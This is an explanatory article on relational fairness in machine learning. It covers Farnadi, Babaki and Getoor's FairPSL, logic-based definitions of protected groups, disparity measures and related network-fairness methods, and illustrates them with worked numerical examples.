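# Golnoosh Farnadi on fairness in relational and statistical relational learning

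## Why can a fairness test based on personal attributes miss discrimination?

Relational fairness defines and limits discrimination in automated decisions by considering people's connections as well as their personal attributes. Most fairness tests in machine learning compare groups that differ in an attribute such as gender. A relational test can also compare people by who supervises them, who reviews their work or which institution they belong to. The computer scientists Golnoosh Farnadi, Behrouz Babaki and Lise Getoor proposed the idea in 2018, along with FairPSL, a method for making predictions that stay within such a fairness limit.

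At the time, Farnadi had just finished a doctorate on modelling social media users and was a postdoctoral researcher in Getoor's group at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Getoor specialises in probabilistic models of graphs and networks. Babaki, then at KU Leuven in Belgium, specialises in combinatorial optimisation and probabilistic reasoning. Farnadi is now an assistant professor at McGill University and a member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute, where she leads a laboratory on algorithmic fairness.

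The work came out in three overlapping papers. Farnadi, Babaki and Getoor set out the idea in *Fairness-Aware Relational Learning and Inference* (2018), a three-page paper that reported no experiments, for a workshop at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in New Orleans. They presented a full paper, *Fairness in Relational Domains* (2018), in the same city that week at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). It added FairPSL and a first test on synthetic data. An extended article, *A Declarative Approach to Fairness in Relational Domains* (2019), followed in the IEEE Data Engineering Bulletin. Its running example is performance reviews inside a company, while the AIES paper used the reviewing of conference papers.

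### Demographic parity and its three measures

Ordinary group fairness starts from two groups. The protected group is the people a test is meant to shield, and the unprotected group is the people they are compared with. The simplest requirement is demographic parity: both groups should receive the favourable decision at the same rate. If A is a yes-or-no decision, with 1 as the favourable answer, and C is a yes-or-no attribute such as being female, the requirement is

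P(A = 1 | C = 0) = P(A = 1 | C = 1).

This equation does not include merit. A company could satisfy it by promoting its best-qualified men and a random selection of women. In the workshop paper, Farnadi and colleagues acknowledged the criticism that demographic parity can lead to very undesirable decisions. Other tests, such as equality of opportunity, compare success rates only among people who deserve the favourable decision. The 2019 article nevertheless deals only with demographic parity.

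Real groups almost never have identical rates, so a test needs a measure of the gap. Let p1 be the share of the protected group that gets a refusal, and p2 the same share for the unprotected group. All three papers use these measures:

- Risk difference: p1 − p2. With no gap it equals 0.
- Risk ratio: p1 / p2. With no gap it equals 1.
- Relative chance: (1 − p1) / (1 − p2), the ratio of the two success rates. With no gap it also equals 1.

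The measures always agree on which group is worse off, but they can differ widely on how much. If a bank refuses 2% of women and 1% of men, the risk ratio is 2, which looks alarming, but the risk difference is only 0.01 and the relative chance is 0.99. If 1% of women and 2% of men obtain a scarce benefit, the risk ratio is 1.01, which looks harmless, but the relative chance is 0.5.

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2012), in *A Study of Top-K Measures for Discrimination Discovery*, searched 1,000 German credit records for subgroups in which a protected group fared badly, and ranked the results by each measure of discrimination. An investigator who read only the top 1,000 results by relative chance would have missed one with a risk ratio of 7.8, when the highest risk ratio in the data was 9.5.

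### The link to UK, EU and US law

According to both 2018 papers, the UK uses risk difference as its legal definition of the fairness measure, the EU Court of Justice favours the risk ratio, and US laws and courts mainly use relative chance. These claims need some care.

The workshop paper cites Pedreschi and colleagues, who wrote only that UK law "mentions" risk difference, which is a much weaker claim than saying the law defines it. Their paper is also inconsistent about the other two measures. Its background section pairs the risk ratio with the EU and relative chance with the US, but its conclusion reverses them. The AIES paper's reference for US law is a list of United Nations instruments, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

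*A multidisciplinary survey on discrimination analysis* (Romei and Ruggieri, 2013) repeated the pairing from the background section but called it "only an approximation of a multi-faceted reality", because the parties to a trial may dispute which measure to use. Ruggieri co-wrote both works, so the survey is not really independent confirmation. It added that the EU has no strict threshold. By 2019 Farnadi and colleagues had weakened the claim to say only that the three legal systems have used these measures.

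The link to American law is the firmest. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal enforcement agencies generally see evidence of adverse impact when the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is below 80% of the most successful group's rate, which is a relative chance below 0.8. This is a rule of thumb, and under the 2010 edition of the Code, smaller differences may also count. The groups in the rule are also defined by personal attributes.

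### What the usual tests assume

In the AIES paper Farnadi and colleagues argued that existing methods for fair machine learning share three assumptions:

1. People are independent of one another, and a list of attributes describes each of them.
2. The values of some of those attributes define the protected group.
3. Each person receives one decision, and the aim is for members of the protected group to receive it fairly.

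A fairness test based on personal attributes is reasonable for a bank that lends to strangers, because one applicant's loan has little to do with another's. Each applicant has an income, a credit history and a gender, and the bank can check whether women get loans at about the same rate as men.

In a workplace, by contrast, the people who are judged also judge each other. Farnadi and her co-authors imagined an organisation in which younger women with older male supervisors have a lower chance of promotion than their male counterparts. An employee's own record holds her age and gender, but to identify this group an analyst also needs the link to her supervisor and the supervisor's age and gender. Lawyers and social scientists already knew that grounds of discrimination can combine. Romei and Ruggieri, for example, discuss intersectional discrimination, where two grounds together produce a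 distinct kind of harm. An analyst can find young women by combining two columns of the same table, but finding those with older male supervisors also requires the supervisors' separate records.

The relational approach drops the assumption that people are independent and lets the definition of a group include their connections. It keeps the assumption of one decision per person, so it would need a further definition to cover a pattern such as a manager dividing a shared budget unequally.

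### An example with 400 employees

In a simpler invented case without the ages, a company has 200 women and 200 men and promotes 80 of each. Half of each group have male supervisors, and the other half have female supervisors.

| Population | Women promoted | Men promoted | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Relative chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All employees | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
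| Male supervisor | 20 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Female supervisor | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 | −0.3 | 0.57 | 2 |

Across the company, 60% of both women and men are refused, so every measure has its ideal value. But among employees with male supervisors, 80% of women and 50% of men are refused. For this group, the risk difference is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, the risk ratio is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, and the relative chance is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, half the American threshold of 0.8. The company-wide rates are equal because men are refused more often than women under female supervisors.

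Such perfect cancellation would be rare, but partial cancellation can also hide a gap. If the company had promoted only 50 of the 100 women with female supervisors, the relative chance for the whole company would be 0.35 / 0.40, or 0.875, which would still pass the four-fifths rule.

Chance probably doesn't explain the difference under male supervisors. The standard approximation that Romei and Ruggieri give for a risk difference puts the 95% confidence interval at about 0.17 to 0.43. If only 20 women and 20 men met a more detailed description, the same promotion rates would give a wider interval, roughly 0.02 to 0.58. Each extra condition, on age, rank or department, shrinks the groups and increases the number of comparisons an analyst might try, and some of those will show a gap by chance.

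The right comparison also depends on who makes the decision. Romei and Ruggieri recall a 1975 study of university admissions by Bickel and colleagues, where splitting the data had the opposite effect. Women seemed to do worse across the university, but the disparity disappeared once the researchers separated the departments. The departmental figures were the correct ones because departments made the decisions. By the same reasoning, if supervisors decide promotions or heavily influence them, the rows for male and female supervisors are the right ones to compare. If a central committee decides without hearing from supervisors, the case for splitting the data is weaker. Even the right comparison gives only what lawyers call prima facie evidence, which an employer can answer with a legitimate reason for the difference.

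This example doesn't require a new theory. Adding a column for the supervisor's gender to each employee's record and running the usual test within each value of that column reveals the gap. Pedreschi and colleagues were already searching for discrimination inside narrow contexts, such as against black applicants among people who wanted a loan for a new car. Farnadi and her colleagues therefore overstated the case when they wrote that existing techniques could not model relations, at least where only one link per person matters.

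The extra column works because every employee in the example has exactly one supervisor. In practice, many employees have several managers above them, and the number varies. Before the test begins, the analyst has to decide whether the column records if any of these managers is male, if all of them are, or if the nearest one is. Each choice picks out a different group. Farnadi and colleagues express the choice as a logical formula over the links. A column also doesn't address the assumption of independence, which is harder to repair.

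### Predictions that depend on each other

Relational data record the attributes of people or things and the links between them. A company's data might include a table of employees, with age, gender and job, and tables of who supervises whom and who has reviewed whom. Statistical relational learning is the family of methods that combine logic with probability to learn and predict from such data. A logical rule expresses a tendency across the links, such as managers sharing the opinions of the people who report to them. A weight on the rule sets how strongly it counts, so the rule can have exceptions.

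These methods often rely on collective inference, which predicts many linked unknowns together so that each prediction can affect the others. The AIES paper shows why this can be useful with the example of a conference program chair who wants to estimate the quality of submitted papers from short summaries of their reviews. Reviewers who have praised one paper are less likely to praise the next, so a guess about the first paper should change the guess about the second, but a model that treats the papers as independent can't make that adjustment.

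The same mechanism can spread bias. In the 2019 article, the company bases promotions on a measure of performance and on the opinions of all the managers above an employee, direct and indirect. Senior managers have too many subordinates to review them all, so the model infers their missing opinions from those of the managers below them. If a team leader writes an unfairly negative review, the model infers that the department head, who has never reviewed the employee, and the director above probably have low opinions too. All three opinions then lower the estimate of whether the employee is qualified, so one person's prejudice counts three times. Deleting the gender column would not remove the prejudice, because it is in the review.

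Farnadi and colleagues expect such bias because of two patterns described in social psychology, the glass ceiling and in-group favouritism. On their account of the glass ceiling, stereotypically masculine criteria and favouritism towards men place women in lower positions, and the resulting lack of women in leadership can then hold back the promotion of other women. Tracing that process requires the company's hierarchy as well as its staff list. In-group favouritism is the tendency to judge people more kindly when they share one's gender, race or religion. They cite research on these biases but offer no workplace data of their own, and they present the case of the younger women as imaginary. They give good reasons to think that relational discrimination can happen, but they don't estimate how often it does.

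In-group favouritism also changes who belongs in the protected group. Farnadi and her co-authors noted that female managers may favour women just as male managers may favour men, which is the pattern in the 400-employee company. The natural comparison there is between employees whose supervisor is of the other gender and employees whose supervisor is of their own. In the first group, 50 of 200 employees are promoted (20 women and 30 men), compared with 110 of 200 in the second. The refusal rates are 75% and 45%, so the risk difference is again 0.3, with a risk ratio of 1.67 and a relative chance of 0.45. The disadvantaged group contains 100 women and 100 men, so the employees' own genders are not enough to identify it.

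## How is the protected group defined when people are connected?

Farnadi, Babaki and Getoor define the protected group with a formula in first-order logic, a standard formal language for describing things and the relations between them. An employee belongs to the group if the formula is true of them. Unlike an extra column in the staff table, the formula works whether an employee has one manager, six or none.

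### From a statement to a group

All three papers define the protected group in the same steps. An atom is a basic statement such as Female(v) or Supervises(u, v), where the variables u and v can stand for any person in the data. An atom with one variable expresses an attribute, and an atom with two expresses a relation. Once people replace the variables, as in Supervises(Ruth, Ana), the atom is either true or false.

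A formula joins atoms with "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬). It can also contain the quantifiers "there is some u" (∃u) and "for every u" (∀u). For example,

∃u (Supervises(u, v) ∧ ¬Female(u))

means that v has at least one male supervisor. The quantifier covers u, but nothing covers v, so v is a free variable. A formula with exactly one free variable works as a test that an analyst can apply to each person in turn. The people who pass are the formula's population.

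A comparison needs two such formulas, and Farnadi and her co-authors call the pair a discriminative pattern. F2 defines the population being compared, such as all employees, and F1 splits that population in two. People who satisfy F1 ∧ F2 form the protected group, and people who satisfy ¬F1 ∧ F2 form the unprotected group. Anyone who doesn't satisfy F2 is in neither group.

The last piece is the decision atom, such as Promoted(v), which records the decision about a person and must contain exactly one variable. The two groups' refusal rates then go into the three measures as p1 and p2.

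An ordinary attribute test is a special case. For the bank that lends to strangers, F1 is Female(v) and F2 is ⊤, which is always true, so the protected group is all the women and the unprotected group is everyone else.

### Three patterns

Each paper has its own main example:

| Paper | F1 | F2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop, 2018 | Female(v) | Young(v) ∧ ∃u (¬Young(u) ∧ ¬Female(u) ∧ Supervises(u, v)) | promotion |
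| AIES, 2018 | ∀u (¬Affiliated(v, u) ∨ ¬TopRank(u)) | Student(v) | presenting a paper |
| Bulletin, 2019 | ∀u (Manager(u, v) → ¬SameGroup(u, v)) | Employee(v) | promotion |

In the workshop paper, Farnadi and colleagues compare young women who have an older male supervisor with young men who also have one. The supervisor appears only in F2, so the test still compares women with men.

The AIES pattern includes the relation in F1. The protected group is students with no affiliation to a top-ranked institute, and Farnadi and colleagues compare them with students who have at least one. Two students with identical personal records can fall into different groups because of where they study. The comparison excludes authors who aren't students.

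In the 2019 article, Farnadi and colleagues define the protected group as employees whose managers all belong to another group, such as the other gender. An employee v is protected if no manager u of v is in the same group as v. The atom Manager(u, v) covers both direct and indirect managers, up to the head of the company.

### How the wording decides who is protected

The word "all" in the 2019 pattern has two consequences. The head of the company, its most powerful person, is in the protected group because they have no manager who could break the rule, which makes the formula vacuously true of them. A woman whose team leader and department head are both men is in the unprotected group if the director above them is a woman, even if that director has never reviewed her.

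This greatly changes the size and make-up of the group. For their main tests, Farnadi and her co-authors generated a company of 100 people in which each manager has five direct subordinates, and randomly labelled everyone A or B. If the levels fill up from the top and the labels are equally likely, the expected numbers are as follows.

| Level | People | Managers above each person | Protected if all managers differ | Protected if at least one differs |
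|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 25 | 2 | 6.3 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 69 | 3 | 8.6 | 60.4 |
| Total | 100 | | 18.4 | 81.6 |

Changing "all" to "at least one" expands the protected group from about 18 people to about 82. Under the "all" wording, more than half of the group are among the 31 people in the top three levels, because people near the top have fewer managers who could share their label. Rank doesn't affect whether someone is qualified in the synthetic company, but it probably would in a real one, and a gap between the groups could then reflect seniority instead of favouritism.

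An analyst can deal with the head of the company by adding the condition "has a manager", ∃u Manager(u, v), to F1 or F2. Adding it to F2 removes the head from the comparison, while adding it to F1 moves the head to the unprotected group.

Moving a condition between F1 and F2 can also leave the protected group unchanged and replace the people on the other side. In the 400-employee company, the 100 women with male supervisors received 20 promotions. Three patterns pick out exactly these women:

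| F1 | F2 | Comparison group | Promoted in comparison group | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | Has a male supervisor | Men with male supervisors | 50 of 100 | 0.30 |
| Has a male supervisor | Woman | Women with female supervisors | 60 of 100 | 0.40 |
| Woman with a male supervisor | Employee | All other employees | 140 of 300 | 0.27 |

The version with gender alone in F1 tests whether women do worse than men under male supervisors. The version with only the supervisor condition in F1 tests whether women do worse under male supervisors than under female ones. The version with both conditions in F1 mixes these questions and is the hardest to interpret. An analysis that reports the protected group and the size of the gap is therefore incomplete unless it also states which conditions are in F1.

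### Who supplies the pattern?

An obvious objection is that somebody has to write F1 and F2 before the test can begin. In the AIES example, the conference organisers have noticed that students from undistinguished institutes are under-represented, and they know that affiliation is unrelated to the quality of a paper. Real organisers would rarely know this. The logic doesn't determine which group needs protection, since it equally allows a pattern that protects students from famous institutes.

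Farnadi and her co-authors acknowledge that they assume the pattern is given in both the AIES paper and the 2019 article. In both, they call automatic discovery "an important and required task" and name discovering patterns in relational data as an interesting next step.

Farnadi and Babaki took up pattern discovery soon afterwards with YooJung Choi and Guy Van den Broeck of the University of California, Los Angeles, but for attributes. *Learning Fair Naive Bayes Classifiers by Discovering and Eliminating Discrimination Patterns* (Choi, Farnadi and colleagues, 2019) studies a simple kind of model that treats a person's attributes as independent of each other once the decision is known. Such a model can still make a prediction when some attributes are missing, which allows another kind of unfairness, where a person's chances may change because they disclosed their gender or race.

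Their "discrimination pattern" is different from the "discriminative pattern" above. Let x be some sensitive facts about a person, y some other facts, and d the favourable decision. The degree of discrimination is

Δ(x, y) = P(d | x, y) − P(d | y).

Suppose a model gives applicants with steady jobs a 60% chance of a loan, but the chance falls to 45% if they also disclose that they are women. Then Δ is −0.15. The pair x, y is a discrimination pattern if the size of Δ exceeds a chosen limit δ. A model with no such pattern is fair under this definition.

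A model can fail this requirement even if it stays within the limit for people who disclose every attribute. Choi and her co-authors give a small model with one sensitive attribute and two others, and set δ at 0.2. Disclosing the sensitive attribute shifts the chance of a favourable decision by at most 0.109 when neither of the other attributes is known, and by at most 0.167 when both are. But for some people who disclose only one of the other attributes, the shift is 0.225, which is over the limit.

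The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of attributes, so checking each one is often impractical. Choi and her co-authors used branch-and-bound search, which builds up a pattern one fact at a time. At each step, the algorithm calculates an upper limit on the discrimination that any longer version of the pattern could reach. If the limit is below δ, it abandons that branch. The independence assumption makes the limit quick to calculate, because the algorithm can find the worst value of each attribute separately.

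The search for the most discriminatory pattern in a set of 1,000 German credit records examined about one in 13 million of the 23 billion possible patterns. It examined a much larger share of the patterns in the COMPAS data, which researchers use to predict reoffending: between 0.8% and 82% of about 15,000, depending on the settings. The most discriminatory COMPAS pattern had a score of 0.42, but it was not very useful because it applied to only 0.02% of people. A second ranking also takes account of how common a pattern is, and its top pattern had a score of 0.19 and covered 3.3% of people.

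The method trains the model, searches for the worst patterns, adds a constraint against each and retrains, repeating until the search finds none. On COMPAS with δ at 0.1, three constraints eliminated all 2,695 patterns, and accuracy fell only from 0.880 to 0.879. On census data used to predict income, accuracy rose from 0.811 to 0.827.

This is good evidence that automatic discovery can work for attributes, though the guarantee depends on the model's independence assumption being true. Choi and colleagues also leave experts to decide which patterns need eliminating. Extending the search to relations would be much harder. A table has a fixed list of columns, but a relational formula can always include one more link, such as the manager's manager or the manager's former colleagues, and can use "some" or "all" at each step. Linked people also affect each other's predictions, so an algorithm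 could no longer find the worst value of each attribute separately.

### Other ways to bring links into fairness

Fairness research is still criticized for treating people as isolated. Ferrara's doctoral thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), names this as one of two fundamental limitations of the field. But researchers who work on networks have mostly kept defining groups by personal attributes and accounted for the links between people elsewhere.

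| Definition | What it compares | Where the links enter |
|---|---|---|
| Relational pattern | People who do and don't fit a formula | The group, or the setting for the comparison |
| Node attribute | People with different attributes | The bias in the predictions |
| Dyadic fairness | Same-group and cross-group pairs | The decision |
| k-hop fairness | Groups' predicted access to people at a fixed distance | The decision and the comparison |
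| Perceived fairness | Each person and their neighbours | The comparison |

The node-attribute approach is the most common, and it is standard for graph neural networks, which make a prediction about each person, or "node", using the data of the people linked to them. Sasaki (2025), in *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, calls group fairness based on sensitive attributes the most popular notion in this field, and measures it partly by the size of the risk difference. In Farnadi's terms, this is the ordinary attribute test. Links can carry bias into the predictions, especially when people mostly connect with others like themselves (homophily). Some of the usual test data are hardly relational. Sasaki points out that the Credit and Bail graphs are really tables to which researchers added links between similar records.

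*Grad2Fair* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) withholds the sensitive attribute from the model during training, validation and testing, but still measures fairness by the gap between groups with different values of that attribute.

Dyadic fairness applies when the decision is itself about a link, as when a social network recommends a new friend. The usual measure is

|E(Ŷ | S = S′) − E(Ŷ | S ≠ S′)|,

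where Ŷ is the predicted score for a link, and S and S′ are the two people's values of an attribute such as gender. This is the difference between the average score for two people from the same group and for two people from different groups. Farnadi's definition can't express this directly, because a decision atom has one variable and a recommendation involves two people. An analyst would have to treat each pair as a thing in its own right.

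Saxena, Fletcher and Pechenizkiy (2022), in *FairSNA*, illustrate the problem with a network of 26 Dutch pupils. They removed about a tenth of the friendships and scored the missing links with two common prediction methods. Friendships between a boy and a girl received lower scores than friendships between pupils of the same gender, so a system that recommended only the highest-scoring links would tend to separate boys and girls further.

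Marey, Viard and Laclau (2026) argue in *k-hop Fairness* that a system can satisfy dyadic fairness without helping people in segregated parts of the network, by recommending cross-group links where the groups already mix, since those links are the easiest to predict. Their alternative is computed at one distance at a time, where k is the number of links on the shortest path between two people. A person's exposure to group s at distance k is the sum of the predicted link probabilities for members of s exactly k links away, divided by the total number of people at that distance. If ten people are two links away from Ana, and four of them are men with a predicted probability of 0.5 each, her exposure to men at that distance is 0.2. The fairness gap is the largest difference between groups in average exposure to any one group.

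This gives every person in a group equal weight, whereas the dyadic measure can depend heavily on a few well-connected people. But someone still has to choose k, and Marey and colleagues found that changing the network to reduce bias at one distance affects bias at others.

Charpentier (2025), in *Perceived Fairness in Networks*, instead changes the comparison to one between each person and their neighbours. A person perceives a decision as fair if their outcome is at least as good as their neighbours' average. The measure is the share of each group who perceive the decision as fair. With yes-or-no decisions, this includes everyone who is accepted, but a rejected person only if all their neighbours were also rejected. Suppose two groups of four people each receive two acceptances. In one group, the two rejected people know only each other. In the other, each rejected person knows someone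 who was accepted. Demographic parity holds, but 100% of the first group and 50% of the second perceive the decision as fair.

The example also shows a flaw in using the measure as a target, because a company could improve its score by keeping rejected people away from successful ones. Charpentier presents a theorem that the gap in perceived fairness grows in proportion to homophily even under demographic parity. A remark after the proof weakens this result considerably, because the main term cancels when the groups have equal average acceptance rates. A gap then requires another cause, such as better-connected people being more successful.

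### Fairness in spreading information

Farnadi's next work on networks also used groups based on attributes. In *A Unifying Framework for Fairness-Aware Influence Maximization*, Farnadi, Babaki and Gendreau (2020) studied how to choose a small number of people to inform first so that a message, such as news of a health campaign, reaches as many others as possible. In their model, each newly informed person has one chance to pass the message along each of their links, with a fixed probability of success. Because the benefit spreads through these links, a group with few connections can lose out even if nobody makes a biased judgement.

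They set out four fairness rules:

- Equality: each group's share of the people informed first matches its share of the population.
- Equity: each group's share of the people eventually reached matches its share of the population.
- Maximin: the proportion reached in the worst-served group is as high as possible.
- Diversity: each group does at least as well as it would with its own share of the starting places and no contact with other groups.

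Equality and equity can conflict. Du, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Procedural and Outcome Fairness in Seed Allocation for Influence Maximization*, give an example with two groups of three people. In group A everyone knows everyone else, while group B has one connected pair and one isolated person. Each person chosen at the start brings one unit of benefit to themselves and to each neighbour. Choosing one person from A and one from B's pair gives A an average benefit of 1 and B an average of 2/3. Choosing B's isolated member as well raises B's average to 1, but B then has twice as many starting places as A.

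*On the Cost of Demographic Parity in Influence Maximization* (2023) notes that, of the four rules, equity corresponds exactly to demographic parity, because if every group's share of the people reached equals its share of the population, every group has the same chance of being reached. Farnadi and her co-authors had instead likened equality and maximin to demographic parity.

Their method writes both the spreading process and the fairness rule as linear constraints for a general-purpose solver, so a new rule doesn't need a new algorithm. They tested it on 20 synthetic networks of 500 people, modelled on an obesity-prevention programme in California, with 25 people informed at the start. Of the four rules, maximin reached the most people, and it also did well for the worst-served group. Diversity left the groups less evenly served than a standard method with no fairness rule. Farnadi and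 colleagues warn that maximin could greatly reduce the total number of people reached if a disadvantaged group had few connections. The solver works from random samples of how the message might spread, and they used 100 because larger numbers made it much slower. *On the Cost of Demographic Parity in Influence Maximization* describes the method as unlikely to be practical for large networks.

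## How does FairPSL make joint predictions fair?

FairPSL extends probabilistic soft logic (PSL), a language of weighted logical rules for relational data. PSL looks for the combination of values for all the unknown statements that best fits the rules. FairPSL does the same but rejects any solution in which the two groups' refusal rates are too far apart.

### Rules that can be partly true

In PSL, every atom has a truth value between 0 and 1. The value can represent a degree of belief, a position in a ranking or a probability used to round the answer to yes or no, according to *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic* (Bach, Broecheler and colleagues, 2017), the main account of the language.

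Farnadi and colleagues wrote eight rules for the AIES example, in which a program chair has to judge papers from short summaries of their reviews:

| Rule | Weight | If | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 1 | A paper has a positive summary and one positive review | Its other review is positive |
| R2 | 1 | A paper's summary is not positive | Its reviews are not positive |
| R3 | 1 | A reviewer is positive about one paper | The same reviewer is not positive about another |
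| R4 | 1 | A paper is of high quality | Its reviews are positive |
| R5 | 1 | A paper is not of high quality | Its reviews are not positive |
| R6 | 1 | (always) | A paper is not of high quality |
| R7 | ∞ | A paper is of high quality | Its author presents at the conference |
| R8 | ∞ | A paper is not of high quality | Its author does not present |

The first six rules describe tendencies, so a solution can break them but incurs a penalty. R7 and R8 have infinite weights, which makes them hard rules that every solution must obey.

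Since statements can be partly true, PSL needs its own versions of the logical connectives. For two truth values m and n:

- "m and n" is max(m + n − 1, 0).
- "m or n" is min(m + n, 1).
- "not m" is 1 − m.

These agree with ordinary logic when m and n are 0 or 1. A rule's distance to satisfaction is the amount by which its "if" part exceeds its "then" part, or 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a reviewer's opinion of one paper is 0.8 and their opinion of another is 0.7. In R3, the "if" part is 0.8 and the "then" part is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, so the distance is 0.5.

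### Finding the most probable answer

PSL applies each rule to every combination of people and papers that fits it, and combines the distances into a probability density:

f(I) = (1/Z) exp[−Σ λ_r d_r(I)^p].

Here I is one assignment of truth values to all the atoms, λ_r is the weight of rule r, d_r is its distance to satisfaction, and Z scales the density so that it integrates to 1. The modeller sets p to 1 to use the distances as they are, or to 2 to square them. Each extra unit of weighted distance makes an assignment about 2.7 times less probable.

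MAP inference finds the most probable values of the unknowns, those that minimise the weighted sum of distances. Suppose the chair knows both reviews of a paper and needs only its quality, H. R4 and R5 penalise any difference between H and each review, and R6 penalises H itself. If both reviews are positive, the squared penalty is 2(1 − H)² + H², which is smallest at H = 2/3. If one is positive and the other negative, the penalty is (1 − H)² + 2H², which is smallest at H = 1/3.

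Without squaring, the answers would jump to 1 and 0. Bach and colleagues call this "winner take all" and point out that squaring lets the result reflect conflicting evidence.

In the actual task, the chair sees only the summaries, so the reviews are unknown too. R3 also connects papers that share a reviewer. PSL therefore has to infer all the unknown values together, which is practical because the problem is convex. Any point on a straight line between two permitted solutions is also permitted, and the penalty has no local minimum worse than the global one, where a solver could get stuck. If every atom had to be strictly true or false, the task would be NP-hard, so no known algorithm could solve every large case in a reasonable time.

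### Adding the fairness limit

A decision is δ-fair if the chosen measure lies within δ of its ideal value. For the risk difference, this means

−δ ≤ p1 − p2 ≤ δ,

while the risk ratio and the relative chance must lie between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. A relative chance with δ = 0.2 has the same lower limit, 0.8, as the American four-fifths rule. The same δ can be strict for one measure and lax for another. If the unprotected group's refusal rate is 2% and δ is 0.1, the protected group's rate can be as high as 12% under the risk difference, but only 2.2% under the risk ratio.

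Let a be the total of refusals in the protected group and c the total in the unprotected group, with n1 and n2 people in each. Decisions have soft values, so someone with a score of 0.3 adds 0.7 of a refusal to the total. The risk difference is a/n1 − c/n2, and multiplying both limits by n1n2 gives two constraints:

n2·a − n1·c − n1·n2·δ ≤ 0

n2·a − n1·c + n1·n2·δ ≥ 0.

The two ratios also give a pair of constraints each, after multiplying by the denominator.

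Farnadi and colleagues then prove that these limits need not make the problem harder. By their Theorem 1, it stays convex if F1 and F2, the formulas that define the groups, contain no unknown atoms and all their atoms have values of exactly 0 or 1.

The proof starts from n1 and n2, which under this condition are fixed numbers that the analyst can count in advance. The total a is n1 minus the sum of the protected group's scores, and c is n2 minus the sum of the unprotected group's scores. Both constraints are therefore linear in the unknown scores, and linear constraints preserve convexity.

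The argument holds only if group membership is known and all-or-nothing. If the model had to infer who belonged to each group, n1 and n2 would be unknown, and the constraints would multiply unknowns together. If someone belonged to a group to degree 0.6, their contribution to a would be max(0.6 − score, 0), which is not linear in the score. *Evaluating AI Group Fairness* (Krasanakis and Papadopoulos, 2024) allows partial membership, but its framework is for evaluating fairness, not for joint prediction.

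### An example with four people

Suppose PSL gives two protected people scores of 0.2 and 0.4, and two unprotected people scores of 0.7 and 0.9. Then a is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 and c is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. The refusal rates are 0.7 and 0.2, so the risk difference is 0.5.

With δ = 0.1, the gap between the groups' average scores has to shrink by 0.4. If the solver makes the smallest total squared change, it moves everyone by 0.2:

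| | Protected | Unprotected | Risk difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.5 |
| After | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.1 |

The unprotected people's scores fall as much as the protected people's scores rise. Raising only the protected scores would also meet the limit but double the total squared change, from 0.16 to 0.32. When the groups differ in size, the smaller group's scores move further. With 10 protected and 90 unprotected people, the protected scores would rise by 0.36 and the others would fall by only 0.04, provided no score reached 0 or 1.

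FairPSL minimises the total penalty from the rules, which does not always mean making the smallest change to the scores. The two are the same in the earlier case where the chair knows the reviews, because the squared penalty there grows with the square of any change in H.

### The limit also changes the model's view of quality

For an author with one paper, R7 prevents the presentation score from being lower than the paper's quality and R8 prevents it from being higher, so the two values are always equal. When the fairness limit raises an author's score from 0.2 to 0.4, the model's estimate of the paper's quality must also rise to 0.4.

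The change can then spread, because R4 and R5 favour higher estimates of that paper's reviews, and R3 favours lower estimates of the same reviewers' opinions of other papers. An author who isn't a student is in neither group, but could still lose out by sharing a reviewer with a student author.

In the 2019 model of promotions, Farnadi and colleagues similarly use two hard rules to tie promotion to being qualified, so a limit on promotions also changes the model's predictions of who is qualified. Other hard rules tie opinions to the reviews employees submitted, but opinions without a submitted review can still change.

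This makes sense if the organisers are right that affiliation is unrelated to quality, because the limit then gives the model true information that the biased reviews concealed. Even then, with 25 students in each group and half of all papers good, chance alone would typically make the groups' proportions of good papers differ by about 0.14. A very small δ therefore imposes more equality than the assumption justifies. If the organisers are wrong, and students at famous institutes write better papers because they get more help, the limit distorts the estimates of quality.

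A modeller could give R7 and R8 finite weights to change the decisions without changing the estimates. Farnadi and colleagues don't discuss this option.

### Could an ordinary column replace the formula?

Theorem 1 has a consequence that Farnadi and her co-authors don't mention. If group membership is known in advance and is strictly yes or no, the analyst can work it out once for each person and store it in a column with the values "protected", "unprotected" and "neither", which is all the fairness constraints need. Any existing method for attributes could use the same column, even where people have several managers.

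Two parts of the approach remain relational: the language and the joint inference. The language defines the column exactly and readably, and lets the analyst recompute it when someone changes manager. With joint inference, FairPSL applies the limit while estimating the reviews, the papers' quality and the decisions together, whereas an ordinary correction adjusts the scores after the model has finished. The practical case for FairPSL over a stored column therefore depends mainly on whether joint inference gives better predictions.

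### Equal average scores and unequal decisions

A conference has to turn soft scores such as 0.45 into decisions to accept or reject papers, but the δ-fairness constraints apply only to the scores. Farnadi and colleagues also calculated their fairness results from these scores.

Suppose ten protected people all have a score of 0.45. In the unprotected group, five people have 0.9 and five have 0. Both averages are 0.45, so the risk difference is 0 and the solution is δ-fair for any δ. The decisions depend on the cut-off:

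| Cut-off | Protected accepted | Unprotected accepted | Risk difference in decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 10 of 10 | 5 of 10 | −0.5 |

The four-person example has the same problem. After the correction, a cut-off of 0.55 accepts one person from each group, but a cut-off of 0.45 accepts one protected and two unprotected people, which is a risk difference of 0.5.

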